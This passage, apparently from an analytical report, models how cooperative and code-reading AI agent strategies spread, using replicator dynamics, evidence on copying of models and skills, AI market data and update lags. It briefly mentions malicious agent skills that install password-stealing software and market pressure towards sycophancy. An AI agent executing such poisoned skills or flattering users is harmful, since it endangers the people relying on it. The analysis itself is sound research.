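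The individual traits support this. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases. The researchers could order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went the same way, mostly from restrictive or commercial licences towards more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. The recorded task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents, usually keeping English, and had descriptions about half as long.

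The replicator equation has no term for this kind of change. If it also affected strategic behaviour, it would matter most for erosion, which happens by chance in the model. Suppose that in each generation 1% of FairBot copies lose the proof search and become CooperateBots, perhaps because developers find it slow, and nobody puts it back. Without defectors, payoffs don't reverse the change, and CooperateBots make up more than half the population after 69 generations. At 15%, the rate at which licences change, this would take five generations. Steady change in the other direction, from CooperateBot to FairBot, would prevent erosion.

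The ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Under the replicator equation, a design with a constant payoff advantage also spreads along an S-curve, growing fastest when it reaches half the population. CliqueBot's curve among DefectBots is more lopsided and grows fastest at two thirds. But we can't tell these cases apart from the Hugging Face curves, because they count all the models ever published in a family. They level off when developers stop making new versions, even if everybody goes on using the old ones. Conformist copying can also produce an S-curve.

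#### What metadata can show

Metadata can establish ancestry where developers recorded it, and it shows which labels change from parent to child. It doesn't show whether a model keeps an agreement or exploits a trusting partner. Behaviour could differ considerably between two models with identical records, or be the same in a parent and child with different licences. Sibling models may also look alike partly because their descriptions were generated automatically. About 30% of derived models have descriptions containing phrases that mark them as automatically generated, and people using the same training software will tend to get the same text.

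The records also lack payoffs, and a large family of models isn't necessarily a widely used one. The model with the most children was an image generator, while the most downloaded was a detector of explicit images. The records leave out closed models, which include many of the strongest. Laufer and colleagues leave to future work whether relatedness predicts cooperation or competition. A direct test would compare the moves of parents, children and unrelated models in the same games.

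### How people copy agent code and prompts

An agent design also includes code and prompts, and people copy these heavily. Much of the evidence concerns agent skills, which are files of instructions, often with some code, that give an agent a new ability. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,470 skills from a public registry. Two thirds closely resembled at least one other skill, and 95% of the matching pairs had different authors. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates. Among skills grouped into families by name, 97% of pairs differed somewhere.

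Similarity doesn't prove copying, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because two people can write similar things independently. In *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked by hand samples of tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Of the pairs that scored high on similarity, they confirmed 60% as copies by one measure and 85% by another. For the files that configure coding agents, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 10.1% rate of exact duplicates across separate public repositories, excluding repositories openly copied from others.

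It is less clear that people copy the best version. Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of the skills in these families had a relative with at least as much length, code and explanation, and more of at least one. But longer skills aren't always better, and a registry lists old versions even if no one uses them. So this is only weak evidence against copying by payoff.

Small differences in text can make a large difference in behaviour. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that installed password-stealing software. Some harmless skills scored 94% to 96% for similarity with these, because the attackers had taken an ordinary skill and added a few lines. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) warns that two different skills can also lead to the same actions, because agents may skip instructions.

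People can also copy a design without seeing it. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether an outsider can rebuild a hidden skill by watching what an agent does with it. The reconstructions recovered some of the skills, and the number depended on the model. The reconstructions that ran were at least as long as the originals, so even the successful ones had different text.

### How partial copying breaks recognition

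Software engineers distinguish four kinds of copied code, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) uses them to describe how language models reproduce code from their training data. CliqueBot recognises almost none of these kinds of copy.

| Kind of copy | What may change | Does CliqueBot cooperate with it? | Does FairBot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | spacing, comments, layout | only if every character matches | yes |
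| Renamed | names, fixed values, types | no | yes, if the rule still works |
| Near-miss | some statements | no | only if the rule survives |
| Semantic | the whole text, but not the function | no | yes, if it finds the proof |

Suppose everyone runs a descendant of one CliqueBot, but two descendants picked at random have the same text only 3% of the time, as with pairs of skills in the same family. The average payoff is 3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.97 = 1.06. A population of FairBots with the same variety of edits would get 3, as long as the edits left the rule intact. The 3% figure comes from skills, which aren't strategies, and a designer who knew that exact text mattered would tell users not to change anything. But users customise agents for their own reasons, and developers cause the same loss of recognition when they release new versions.

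Partial copying also slows CliqueBot down. Let q be the chance that an owner who adopts CliqueBot copies it exactly. An altered copy matches nothing and earns 1, like a DefectBot, so the growth of the exact version is multiplied by q. If half of the copies are exact, CliqueBot takes about 103 units of time to go from 1% to 50%, instead of 51. If one in ten is exact, it takes more than 500.

If owners also edit the copies they already have, CliqueBot can fail to spread at all. When a fraction e of exact copies change per unit of time, and new adopters copy exactly, its share follows

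ẋ = x(2x(1 − x) − e).

With e at 10%, CliqueBot grows only if its starting share is above 5.3%, and it levels off at about 95%. If e is above 50%, it shrinks from any starting share. Claim 4 (exclusion) therefore depends on exact copying as well as on the payoffs, because a clique can hold off every rival and still collapse when its own members edit their copies.

A looser test of similarity would recognise more copies, but it would also let in impostors, as happened to the CloneBots in *The Darwin Game*. AI coding tools could make copies easier or harder to recognise, because they sometimes reproduce code word for word and sometimes rename everything to fit the user's project. *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software* (Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda) suggests that widespread use of these tools may reduce the variety of software, which would help strategies that rely on similarity, though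 probably not enough for those that require an exact match.

### When copies meet each other more often

The models assume that agents meet at random. Copies of one design may meet more often than they would by chance, for instance because their users share a platform. Biologists call this assortment. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and a randomly chosen agent otherwise.

Assortment can help even a program that doesn't read code. A rare CooperateBot among DefectBots earns 3 with probability r and otherwise 0, so it expects 3r. The DefectBots earn 1. CooperateBot can therefore invade when r exceeds 1/3. At a share x, its advantage is

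3r − 1 − (1 − r)x,

which falls as it spreads, because defectors find more cooperators to exploit. With r at 0.4, CooperateBot grows until it has a third of the population and then stops. It takes over completely only when r is at least one half.

Any assortment helps CliqueBot. With assortment r, its advantage over DefectBot becomes 2r + 2(1 − r)x, where x is CliqueBot's share of the population, so the advantage no longer vanishes when x is tiny. When r is 10%, CliqueBot takes about 13 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to half.

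Assortment also makes erosion less dangerous. In a population of FairBots and CooperateBots, a rare DefectBot's expected payoff is 1 + 4c(1 − r), where c is CooperateBot's share. At r = 0.2, DefectBot can enter only if c exceeds 62.5%, compared with 50% under random meetings. If r is at least 0.5, it can't enter at all.

The studies of copying don't record which agents deal with each other, so r can't be estimated from them. r could also be lower than it would be if agents met at random. For example, a company's purchasing agents mostly deal with suppliers' agents and may never meet copies of themselves.

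### How release size changes Claim 1

The length of the invasion in Claim 1 depends heavily on CliqueBot's starting share. The table gives the time CliqueBot takes to grow to half of a population of DefectBots under the replicator equation.

| CliqueBot's starting share | Random meetings | Assortment of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 502 | 24 |
| 1% | 51 | 13 |
| 5% | 10 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 3.6 |

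Under random meetings, nine tenths of the time CliqueBot takes to grow from 1% to one half of agents is spent reaching 10%. A developer who releases it to 10% of agents at once skips that stage. Every copy then has partners from the start, and the release can exceed the minimum share CliqueBot needs to spread when there are frictions. With a reading cost of 0.1 per meeting, CliqueBot grows from 10% to one half in about seven units of time.

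So the claim is more secure for a large release, but selection explains less of the outcome, because the developer's decision makes CliqueBot common enough that its payoffs can then spread it. The theory of rare invaders explains little about that decision.

Releases on this scale seem possible. The ten most prolific authors wrote about a quarter of the skills that Zhu and colleagues examined, and ten developers accounted for 27.6% of the Model Context Protocol tools that Kim and colleagues extracted. But these are shares of published work, and a developer's share of running agents could be much larger or smaller.

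The same arithmetic applies if a faulty update turns 90% of a FairBot population into DefectBots. The remaining FairBots recover to half the population in about five units of time, but if the update reaches 99.9% of the population, recovery takes 502. Claim 2 (defence) holds in both cases, but if the update reaches every FairBot, owners have none left to copy.

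## Do markets favour agents that earn more?

Most people who use an agent will buy it or get it with something they already had, rather than copy its code from somebody else. In the models, an agent's payoff directly sets how fast its type grows, but in a market the payoff goes to the agent's user, and the developer gains only if that user stays, pays more or brings in others.

### From payoff to sales

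Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe demand for AI agents as derived demand in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), meaning that people want an agent for what it gets them. This supports the models' assumption that agents that earn more spread. A user whose agent gets better deals should be happier, more people should adopt that agent, and its developer should have more money to keep selling it. In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a model "reproduces" in this way if its buyers are happy with it.

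But the effect of higher earnings can shrink at each step. If users notice half of a difference in earnings and act on a fifth of what they notice, only a tenth of the difference affects sales.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people are more satisfied with agents that earn them more. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

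Users barely noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku. If people had no real preference, at least 17 would favour Opus about one time in six. This was a small pilot with household goods, and a company that places thousands of orders would probably measure the prices it pays.

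Some of Opus's gains came at the other party's expense. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. In the replicator equation, a loss like this slows the growth of the loser's design, but a buyer who doesn't notice the loss has no reason to switch agents. The other party may also be a person with no agent to replace. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, most of which don't disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI, which makes it harder to attribute a loss to an agent's design.

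Unnoticed losses would make erosion (Claim 3) much worse. Suppose CooperateBot's owners can't tell when a defector has exploited their agent, and believe it earned 1 when it actually earned 0. CooperateBot then seems to do as well as FairBot, so owners stop switching between them. DefectBot's lead over FairBot becomes 2(c − f), where c and f are the shares of CooperateBot and FairBot. If CooperateBots outnumber FairBots when the first defectors arrive, they continue to outnumber them, and DefectBot takes over. In the original model, FairBot eventually drove the defectors out.

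#### Price, brand and switching costs

Satisfaction doesn't always change what users buy, and dissatisfied users often stay. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied sales of language models to businesses, using data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they accounted for only 25% to 45% of use during 2025, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the tests may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support.

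Price matters when little else differs. When several providers sold the same model, a provider that cut its price by 1% gained slightly more than 1% in use. But *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found only a weak link between price and use across different models.

Large customers also seldom switch providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites estimates that 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. Demirer and colleagues found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet drew most of their use from older versions. Much of the competition is therefore between versions of one company's product, and the company decides which versions to offer.

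An agent can also spread because of what it is bundled with. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2016), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, modelled firms in the same supply chain and showed that weak firms can expand because they have strong partners.

The last step, from profit to growth, depends on the developer. Holm (2014) notes that managers of highly productive firms may pursue goals other than growth, so the effect of productivity on growth depends on how much of their profit firms reinvest.

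### When payoff is one merit among many

To see how much this matters, add other merits to the earlier formula for a design's growth rate:

gᵢ = a + 0.1πᵢ + 0.9mᵢ,

where πᵢ is the design's expected payoff and mᵢ is a score for everything else that buyers care about, on the same scale from 0 to 5.

In a population of FairBots with very few DefectBots, FairBot's payoff lead is 2, which adds 0.2 to its growth rate. A DefectBot design that scores 0.22 higher on its other merits gains 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.2, which cancels that lead. An advantage of 0.22 is less than 5% of the scale, so a slightly better interface might be enough. The advantage a rival needs depends on how much weight buyers give to payoff.

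| Weight on payoff | Lead in other merits that cancels a payoff lead of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

Claim 2 (defence) says that defectors can't invade such a population. Let y be DefectBot's share and m its lead in other merits. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9,

ẏ = y(1 − y)(0.9m − 0.2(1 − y)).

If m is above 0.22, DefectBots replace every FairBot, whatever share they start with. With m at 0.1, FairBots still repel a small group of DefectBots, but DefectBots win if they start above 55%. In the original model, FairBots did better than DefectBots at every mix of the two. Even when the other merits are equal, FairBots take ten times as long to drive DefectBots out.

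Claim 1 (entry) is weakened more, because CliqueBot has only a tiny payoff lead when it is rare. If DefectBot is better on other merits by 0.05, CliqueBot must exceed 22.5% of the population to grow.

#### Merits that come together

The example treats payoff and other merits as separate, but they may occur together in the same products. The economists Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe call this confounded selection and argue that replicator models with a single trait can't account for it. They examine how strongly selection acts on each characteristic and how the characteristics vary together.

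In the example, the pressure of selection on average payoff at any moment is

0.1 Var(π) + 0.9 Cov(π, m),

where Var(π) measures how much payoffs differ between designs and Cov(π, m) measures how far higher payoffs go with better other merits. If both vary equally, selection pushes average payoff down whenever their correlation is below −0.11. That could happen if the check of an opponent's code made an agent slow or expensive.

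A positive correlation has the opposite effect. Opus bargained better than Haiku, so businesses that choose the stronger model for its programming would also get better bargaining. But the five claims are about strategies, not general ability. A strong model could follow DefectBot's rule as easily as FairBot's, so a preference for strong models favours neither.

### Tests on ordinary firms

Economists also use the replicator equation to describe firms' market shares, with productivity in place of payoff. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues tested this on 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They measured productivity as value added per employee and growth as the yearly change in sales.

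One study split each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside firms and the movement of employment towards more productive firms. In the median industry, this movement accounted for 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain. In Germany it was −1%, because employment shifted slightly towards less productive firms.

They then estimated how well a firm's productivity explains its sales growth, using its current, previous-year and average productivity. Earlier work had left out the average and so attributed the benefits of a lasting productivity lead to unknown features of the firm. In the median industry, productivity explained 19% of the variation in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the United States and 14% in Britain. Dosi and colleagues expect any bias in their method to exaggerate these figures.

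Nearly all of that came from changes in productivity. A firm that became 10% more productive grew about two percentage points faster that year, but a firm that had always been 10% more productive than its rivals grew hardly any faster. This is a problem for the replicator equation, in which growth depends on the size of a firm's lead, no matter how long the firm has held it.

Dosi and colleagues suggest that they may have compared firms that don't compete. A Fiat 500 isn't a rival to a Ferrari, but the equation might still work within each segment of the car market. The market for AI models has segments too. Demirer and colleagues found that no single model led in every use, and that programmers chose much more capable models than people who wanted translations. A fair test on agents would have to compare them within one kind of work at a time.

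Other studies of firms mostly agree that selection is weak. In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Dosi and several colleagues found little or no link between growth and either productivity or profitability among Italian and French firms. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (2017), Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri found that among new American firms, the more productive ones were more likely to survive, but relative profitability made no significant difference.

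A percentage of explained variation can be converted roughly into a weight in the growth formula. If payoff and other merits vary equally and independently, a weight of 0.1 on payoff explains only about 1% of the differences in growth. To explain 14% to 19%, the weight would have to be about 0.3, and a rival would then need a lead of 0.8 to 1.0 in other merits, instead of 0.22, to cancel FairBot's payoff advantage. The near-zero effect of productivity levels would imply a weight close to zero. Factory productivity is a loose stand-in for what an agent earns, so these figures are only a guide to what weights are plausible.

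### How fast shares of AI models change

Software buyers can switch products faster than car buyers, and those on OpenRouter do. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, and that Google's rose above 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with a new coding model. The ten most used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February.

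Market shares swung even more among open models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Meta's share of open-model use on inference platforms, which run models for customers, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter reached 75.6% in June 2025 and fell to 31.1% by January 2026.

So buyers react quickly to better models, at least where changing models is easy. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies. But according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, even in large companies Anthropic's share of spending on language models grew from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. Companies mostly added providers instead of replacing them, so a model can lose market share without losing customers.

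None of these figures tests the replicator and invasion models, because the data don't include what agents earn from dealing with each other. Nearly half of recent use on OpenRouter was for programming, and a language model can win those customers by writing good code, whatever it would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A handful of suppliers

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for providers of language models at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026. About five equal firms would produce the later figure, and the four largest providers still had 81% of the market.

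The trend can go the other way when measured in money. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that concentration among model creators on OpenRouter, weighted by dollars, rose by 72% between January 2024 and April 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, earned about 15% of the dollars there, roughly a third of their share of tokens. The two studies cover different markets, so they don't necessarily conflict, but we can't safely say that the whole market is becoming less concentrated.

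Agents are at least as concentrated as models. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Their index covers prominent products, mostly from large companies, and may not represent the many small agents that people build for themselves. Use of open-weight models is also concentrated. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that two model families received 57% of the calls in one sample of open-weight model use.

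This is a problem for the assumption of a large population. Although there may well be enough running agents, too few companies decide how those agents behave.

OpenAI has 34% of the market in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*. If a company that size changes how its model treats other agents, about a third of the population could change at once, and the company may not have compared payoffs first. Erosion could be just as sudden. Drift might take a very long time to turn half of a FairBot population into CooperateBots, but if three of four suppliers with about 20% each drop the proof search to save computing power, CooperateBots immediately make up about 60% of the population and defectors can enter.

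Companies that build agents add their own code and instructions to a shared model, so two agents that both run on Claude can follow different strategies. There are therefore many more agent designs than model suppliers, but a change to one of the big models affects many designs at once.

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two agents picked at random have the same supplier, which was 46% in early 2023 and 21% in early 2026. If suppliers gave their models a way to recognise each other, the small group of newcomers in Claim 1 would start out with plenty of partners.

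### Is selection by consumers benign?

The Marginal Revolution post argues that the pressures on AI models are "relatively benign" because people buy what pleases them. It contrasts this with human mating, where some women may prefer unfaithful men. That preference can persist even though it makes the women worse off, because their sons may inherit the trait and have many children. Buyers of AI have no such reason to choose a product that is bad for them. The post describes pressure towards both usefulness and sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement with whatever the user says.

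The post makes an exception for military buyers, who will fund models that are good at killing. Armies also value obedience, so the danger there comes from people who give evil or badly mistaken orders. The post suggests that a bigger consumer market could be a counterweight, and leaves open whether financial firms will choose models more as consumers do or as armies do.

The argument is reasonable about the buyer's own interests, but a buyer can be pleased by a gain that comes from someone else's loss. When DefectBot replaces CooperateBot, everyone ends up worse off, even though no buyer chose a product that was bad for them given what everyone else was using.

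Conditional cooperators can break this pattern, but only if buyers give payoffs enough weight. Buyers probably come closest to doing this in finance, since trading firms measure profits carefully. But in finance one side's gain is often the other's loss, so the replicator equation may fit best where selection by buyers is worst for everyone else.

High satisfaction doesn't prove that a product has improved, either. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) models a system whose users belong to several groups, and the groups that get more accurate predictions grow while the others shrink. Even if the system never changes, its average accuracy rises because the group it serves best takes over. A developer who surveyed only current users could mistake this rise for an improvement in the product.

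### What happens to full cooperation

Nearly all the runs behind Claim 5 (destination) ended with DupocBot sharing the population with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both. These bots then earn equal payoffs, so even a small difference in price or convenience decides which one spreads.

Suppose buyers slightly prefer CooperateBot to DupocBot because it doesn't have to search for proofs. If earnings have a weight of 0.1 and other merits a weight of 0.9, and CooperateBot leads by 0.05 in other merits, its share of a population containing only these two grows from one third to two thirds in about 31 units of time. At that point a DefectBot would earn as much as either of them, and it would earn more if CooperateBot's share grew further.

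DupocBot should stop the defectors, but it grows faster than CooperateBot only while DefectBots make up more than 45% of the population. Each meeting with a defector lowers CooperateBot's payoff by 1, which reduces its growth rate by only 0.1. If DefectBot and DupocBot are equal in their other merits, the three types grow equally fast only at a mix of about 37% CooperateBot, 45% DefectBot and 18% DupocBot. That mix is unstable, and the swings around it widen until one type or another almost disappears. In a finite population, DupocBot could die out during these swings, which would make defection permanent.

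If buyers instead prefer DupocBot, it replaces CooperateBot, and cooperation becomes more secure than in the original experiment. DefectBot could then invade only if its lead in other merits exceeded 0.22, the same figure as for Claim 2.

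## What do retraining and update lags change?

In the replicator equation, the population responds instantly to the current mix of types, and each type's code never changes. Owners of real agents look at results that are weeks or months old, and developers keep releasing new versions. Old information mostly makes population swings larger, while a new version can stop programs from recognising each other.

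### Reacting to old payoffs

The update lag is the time between a change in the population and the response to it. Its best-known effect is on mixed populations that last because each type does better when it is rare. None of the ten pairings of the five programs produces such a mix, but a market can. In the earlier example, buyers' preference for agents that never cheat kept CooperateBot and DefectBot at half the population each.

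Let x be the share of one type, and let its growth advantage over the other be k(x* − x), so that it gains when its share is below x* and loses above. If owners respond to payoffs from τ units of time ago, then

ẋ(t) = k x(t)(1 − x(t))(x* − x(t − τ)).

Write z for the distance x − x*. When z is small, the equation reduces to

ż(t) = −a z(t − τ), where a = k x*(1 − x*).

Solutions have the form e^(λt), which requires λ = −a e^(−λτ). Without a delay, λ is −a and any disturbance dies away. As the delay grows, the disturbance starts to oscillate, and it stops dying away when λ becomes a purely imaginary number iω. Matching the real and imaginary parts then gives cos ωτ = 0 and ω = a sin ωτ. The smallest delay that satisfies both has ω = a and aτ = π/2, so the mix is stable only while

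k x*(1 − x*) τ < π/2.

With k = 2 and x* = 0.5, a is 0.5 and the limit on the delay is π, or about 3.1 time units. When the delay is longer, owners keep copying a type because it was rare more than 3.1 units ago, although it has since become too common. Near the limit, a full cycle lasts about four times the delay.

Whether 3.1 units is a long delay depends on how quickly shares change. If a payoff advantage of 1 takes a month to multiply a rare type's share by 2.7, the limit is about three months, so owners who act on figures from the previous quarter are almost at it. If it takes a year, the limit is just over three years. Swings are also slower when buyers give payoffs little weight. If k falls by a factor of ten, the limit rises to 31 units.

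#### Lags in information and lags in growth

Alboszta and Miękisz (2004), in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, compare two kinds of delay. In their social model, players imitate whichever type earned more some time ago. They prove that the mix is stable for short delays and oscillates for long ones, as in the derivation above. In their biological model, new players appear some time after their parents played, in numbers that depend on how many parents there were and what they earned. Here the mix is stable for any delay.

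The new arrivals reflect the old population after one round of selection, so their mix lies between the old share and x*, and adding them cannot push the population past x*. An owner who reads last quarter's results and switches agents today has the first kind of lag. A company that orders computing power based on this quarter's earnings and receives it next quarter is closer to the second.

Lags can also differ between types. Tembine, Altman and El-Azouzi (2007), in *Asymmetric Delay in Evolutionary Games*, work out when a mix of two types with different information lags is stable. Under their conditions, the stability of a mix of CooperateBot and DefectBot depends on which type's payoffs are delayed. When CooperateBots become more common, both types earn more, but DefectBot's payoff rises faster, which pulls CooperateBot's share back down. If owners see DefectBot's payoffs late and CooperateBot's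 at once, CooperateBot looks better when it is already too common, and the longest delay at which the mix stays stable falls from 3.1 units to about 0.55. If only CooperateBot's payoffs are delayed, the mix is stable however long the delay.

The swings can be severe. Tembine and colleagues simulated a contest between aggressive and peaceful types, with a delay of 7 time units for the aggressive type and almost none for the peaceful one. The aggressive type nearly disappeared for about ten time units before recovering. Real populations are finite, so they might lose it for good.

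When only some players have old information, a small chance of delay can also stabilise a mix that a large chance would upset, according to *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability*. Suppose everybody responds together once per round, and an excess of 1 percentage point produces a shortage of 1.2 points in the next round, so the errors grow. If 10% of players respond to figures one round older, the responses partly cancel and the errors shrink. If 90% do, the errors grow again.

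#### When one type's copies arrive late

In the biological model, a delay that affects both types equally is harmless, but Miękisz and Bodnar (2021), in *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays*, found that unequal delays move the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators can take over from some starting mixes if their offspring arrive sooner than those of defectors.

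The same effect can work against FairBot, for instance if owners need longer to install its proof search. Miękisz and Bodnar treat payoffs as numbers of offspring, so unlike in the replicator equation, adding the same amount to every payoff matters. Add 1 to each, so that a population of DefectBots grows instead of merely replacing itself. DefectBot then earns 2 from everyone and FairBot earns 2 + 2x, where x is FairBot's share. A population of DefectBots multiplies by e^τ while a FairBot owner waits τ for a new copy, so FairBot's payoff is worth only (2 + 2x)e^(−τ). It beats DefectBot only when

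x > e^τ − 1.

If the wait is a tenth of an agent's average lifetime, FairBot grows only if it makes up more than 10.5% of the population. If the wait is longer than about 0.69 lifetimes, FairBot loses whatever its share. The wait therefore creates a barrier to Claim 1 (entry), and a long enough wait also defeats Claim 2 (defence). These results depend on fast growth. With the original payoffs, a population of DefectBots only replaces itself, and FairBot still wins whatever the wait.

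### Why strict equilibria survive a delay

A strict equilibrium is much less sensitive to old information than a mix. Suppose nearly everyone uses the resident type, and newcomers have a small share ε. At a strict equilibrium, newcomers earn less than residents by some amount g, and by continuity they still earn less when a few more of them are present. If their share has been small for the whole of the last τ units, the old payoffs that owners see also favour the residents. Newcomers therefore shrink, their share remains small, and the argument applies again. To a first approximation,

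ε̇(t) = −g ε(t),

and the delay does not appear. It makes a difference near a mix because the payoff gap there is zero, so the direction of growth depends on small changes that owners notice late.

This protects Claim 4 (exclusion), since a pair of CliqueBots is a strict equilibrium. Claims 1 and 2 also keep their direction when information is late, because a CliqueBot or FairBot never earns less than a DefectBot, whatever the mix of agents. The delay only slows the change. If owners' figures are 10 time units old, CliqueBots that start at 1% of a population of DefectBots need about 75 units to reach half of it, instead of 51.

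The protection is only local. In *Evolution with Delay*, Oaku (2002) found that when players best-respond to an earlier state of the population, shares can cycle even in games where players want to match each other. Two versions of CliqueBot that differ in a comment form such a game. If owners always move towards the version that was more common 2 time units ago, the share of one version can swing between about 23% and 77%, with a full cycle every 2.4 units. This cycle is unstable. If owners move towards one version for slightly longer than they move towards the other, its next period of growth is longer still, and it eventually takes over.

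### Late information and outbreaks of defection

Delay harms the source-reading strategies most through Claim 3 (erosion). If owners act on old figures, they keep adopting DefectBot after it has lost its advantage. The table gives numerical solutions for the earlier example, in which a tiny group of DefectBots enters a mix of 70% CooperateBot and 30% FairBot.

| Age of the payoffs that owners see | DefectBot's peak share | FairBot's lowest share |
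|---|---|---|
| Current | 33% | 30% |
| 1 unit | 68% | 21% |
| 2 units | 89% | 9% |

FairBot recovers in all three cases, but a small population might lose its last FairBots during the worst of them. PrudentBot avoids this problem because it keeps CooperateBots from accumulating. The runs behind Claim 5 (destination) had no delay. With a delay, the same kind of overshoot could bring some of them closer to losing DupocBot on the way to cooperation.

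### How long the lags are

The market figures measure how often customers switch models, but not how old the information behind each switch was, so they don't give a realistic τ for the equations.

Developers also affect the lag directly. They commonly let business customers pin a version of a model, which then stays the same until the developer retires it on a date announced in advance. A customer who pins a version has in effect chosen not to respond until then. Retirement removes a design regardless of its payoff. The lag therefore depends partly on the developer's schedule, and many of its customers may respond on the same day.

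### When a new release meets an old one

Pinning also keeps old and new versions running side by side, which is a serious problem for programs that compare text. A new CliqueBot release and the old one defect against each other even if the developer only corrected a spelling mistake. Let s be the new release's share, and suppose it brings an extra benefit b per encounter, perhaps because it makes fewer errors.

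- The new release expects 3s + (1 − s) + b = 1 + 2s + b.
- The old release expects 3(1 − s) + s = 3 − 2s.

Upgrading pays only when s is greater than (2 − b)/4.

| Extra benefit per encounter | Share above which the new release pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 1.6 | 10% |
| 2 or more | any share |

An owner who upgrades first loses cooperation worth 2, so they have no reason to do so unless the improvement, b, is worth at least 2. If b is 0.4, the new release does worse than the old one when more than 60% of owners have pinned the old version.

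A developer can get past the barrier by moving most customers at once. Switching everyone on a single day avoids any loss of cooperation, because the old and new versions never meet, but a faulty release then reaches everyone. In a gradual switch, the average payoff, excluding b, falls to 2 when half the customers have moved. If customers move at a steady rate over 90 days, the total loss equals that of 30 days without any cooperation.

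Where buyers care mostly about things other than payoff, a new release can spread despite the loss. Under the market formula that gives payoff a weight of 0.1, a release grows from any share if it leads by more than 0.22 in other merits. Cooperation collapses during the changeover and returns once everybody has upgraded, unless another release arrives first. If four versions are always in use in equal shares, the average payoff stays at 1.5. So Claim 4 still holds against outsiders with no other advantage, but a clique can lose most of its cooperation when its own developer releases improved versions.

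### Recognising behaviour instead of text

The spelling mistake does not affect FairBot. If a new FairBot release keeps the rule and adds a benefit b, it earns 3 + b against both releases while the old one earns 3, so the new release grows from any starting share. With b at 0.4, it goes from 1% to half the population in about 11 time units.

This assumes that each version can still find a proof about the other. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify, so it won't cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled to verify. Searching through all possible proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long. A program could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but a proof written for one version may not work for the next. Critch and colleagues expect that two DupocBots could cooperate on an ordinary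 computer, but they leave open how different the two could be.

Programs that run their opponents don't need proofs to cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, A runs B, which usually runs A, and so on, until one run cooperates without starting another. Each earlier run then copies the move of the run it started, so both programs cooperate. With ε at 5%, each program starts a chain that averages 20 runs, including its own.

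The small probability has to be small for a reason. A DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε against this program, which is 1.2 when ε is 5%. A more careful cheat could cooperate with some probability q, and it would earn

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

Full cooperation is its best choice only if ε is at most one third. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of two thirds for a game in which exploiting a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

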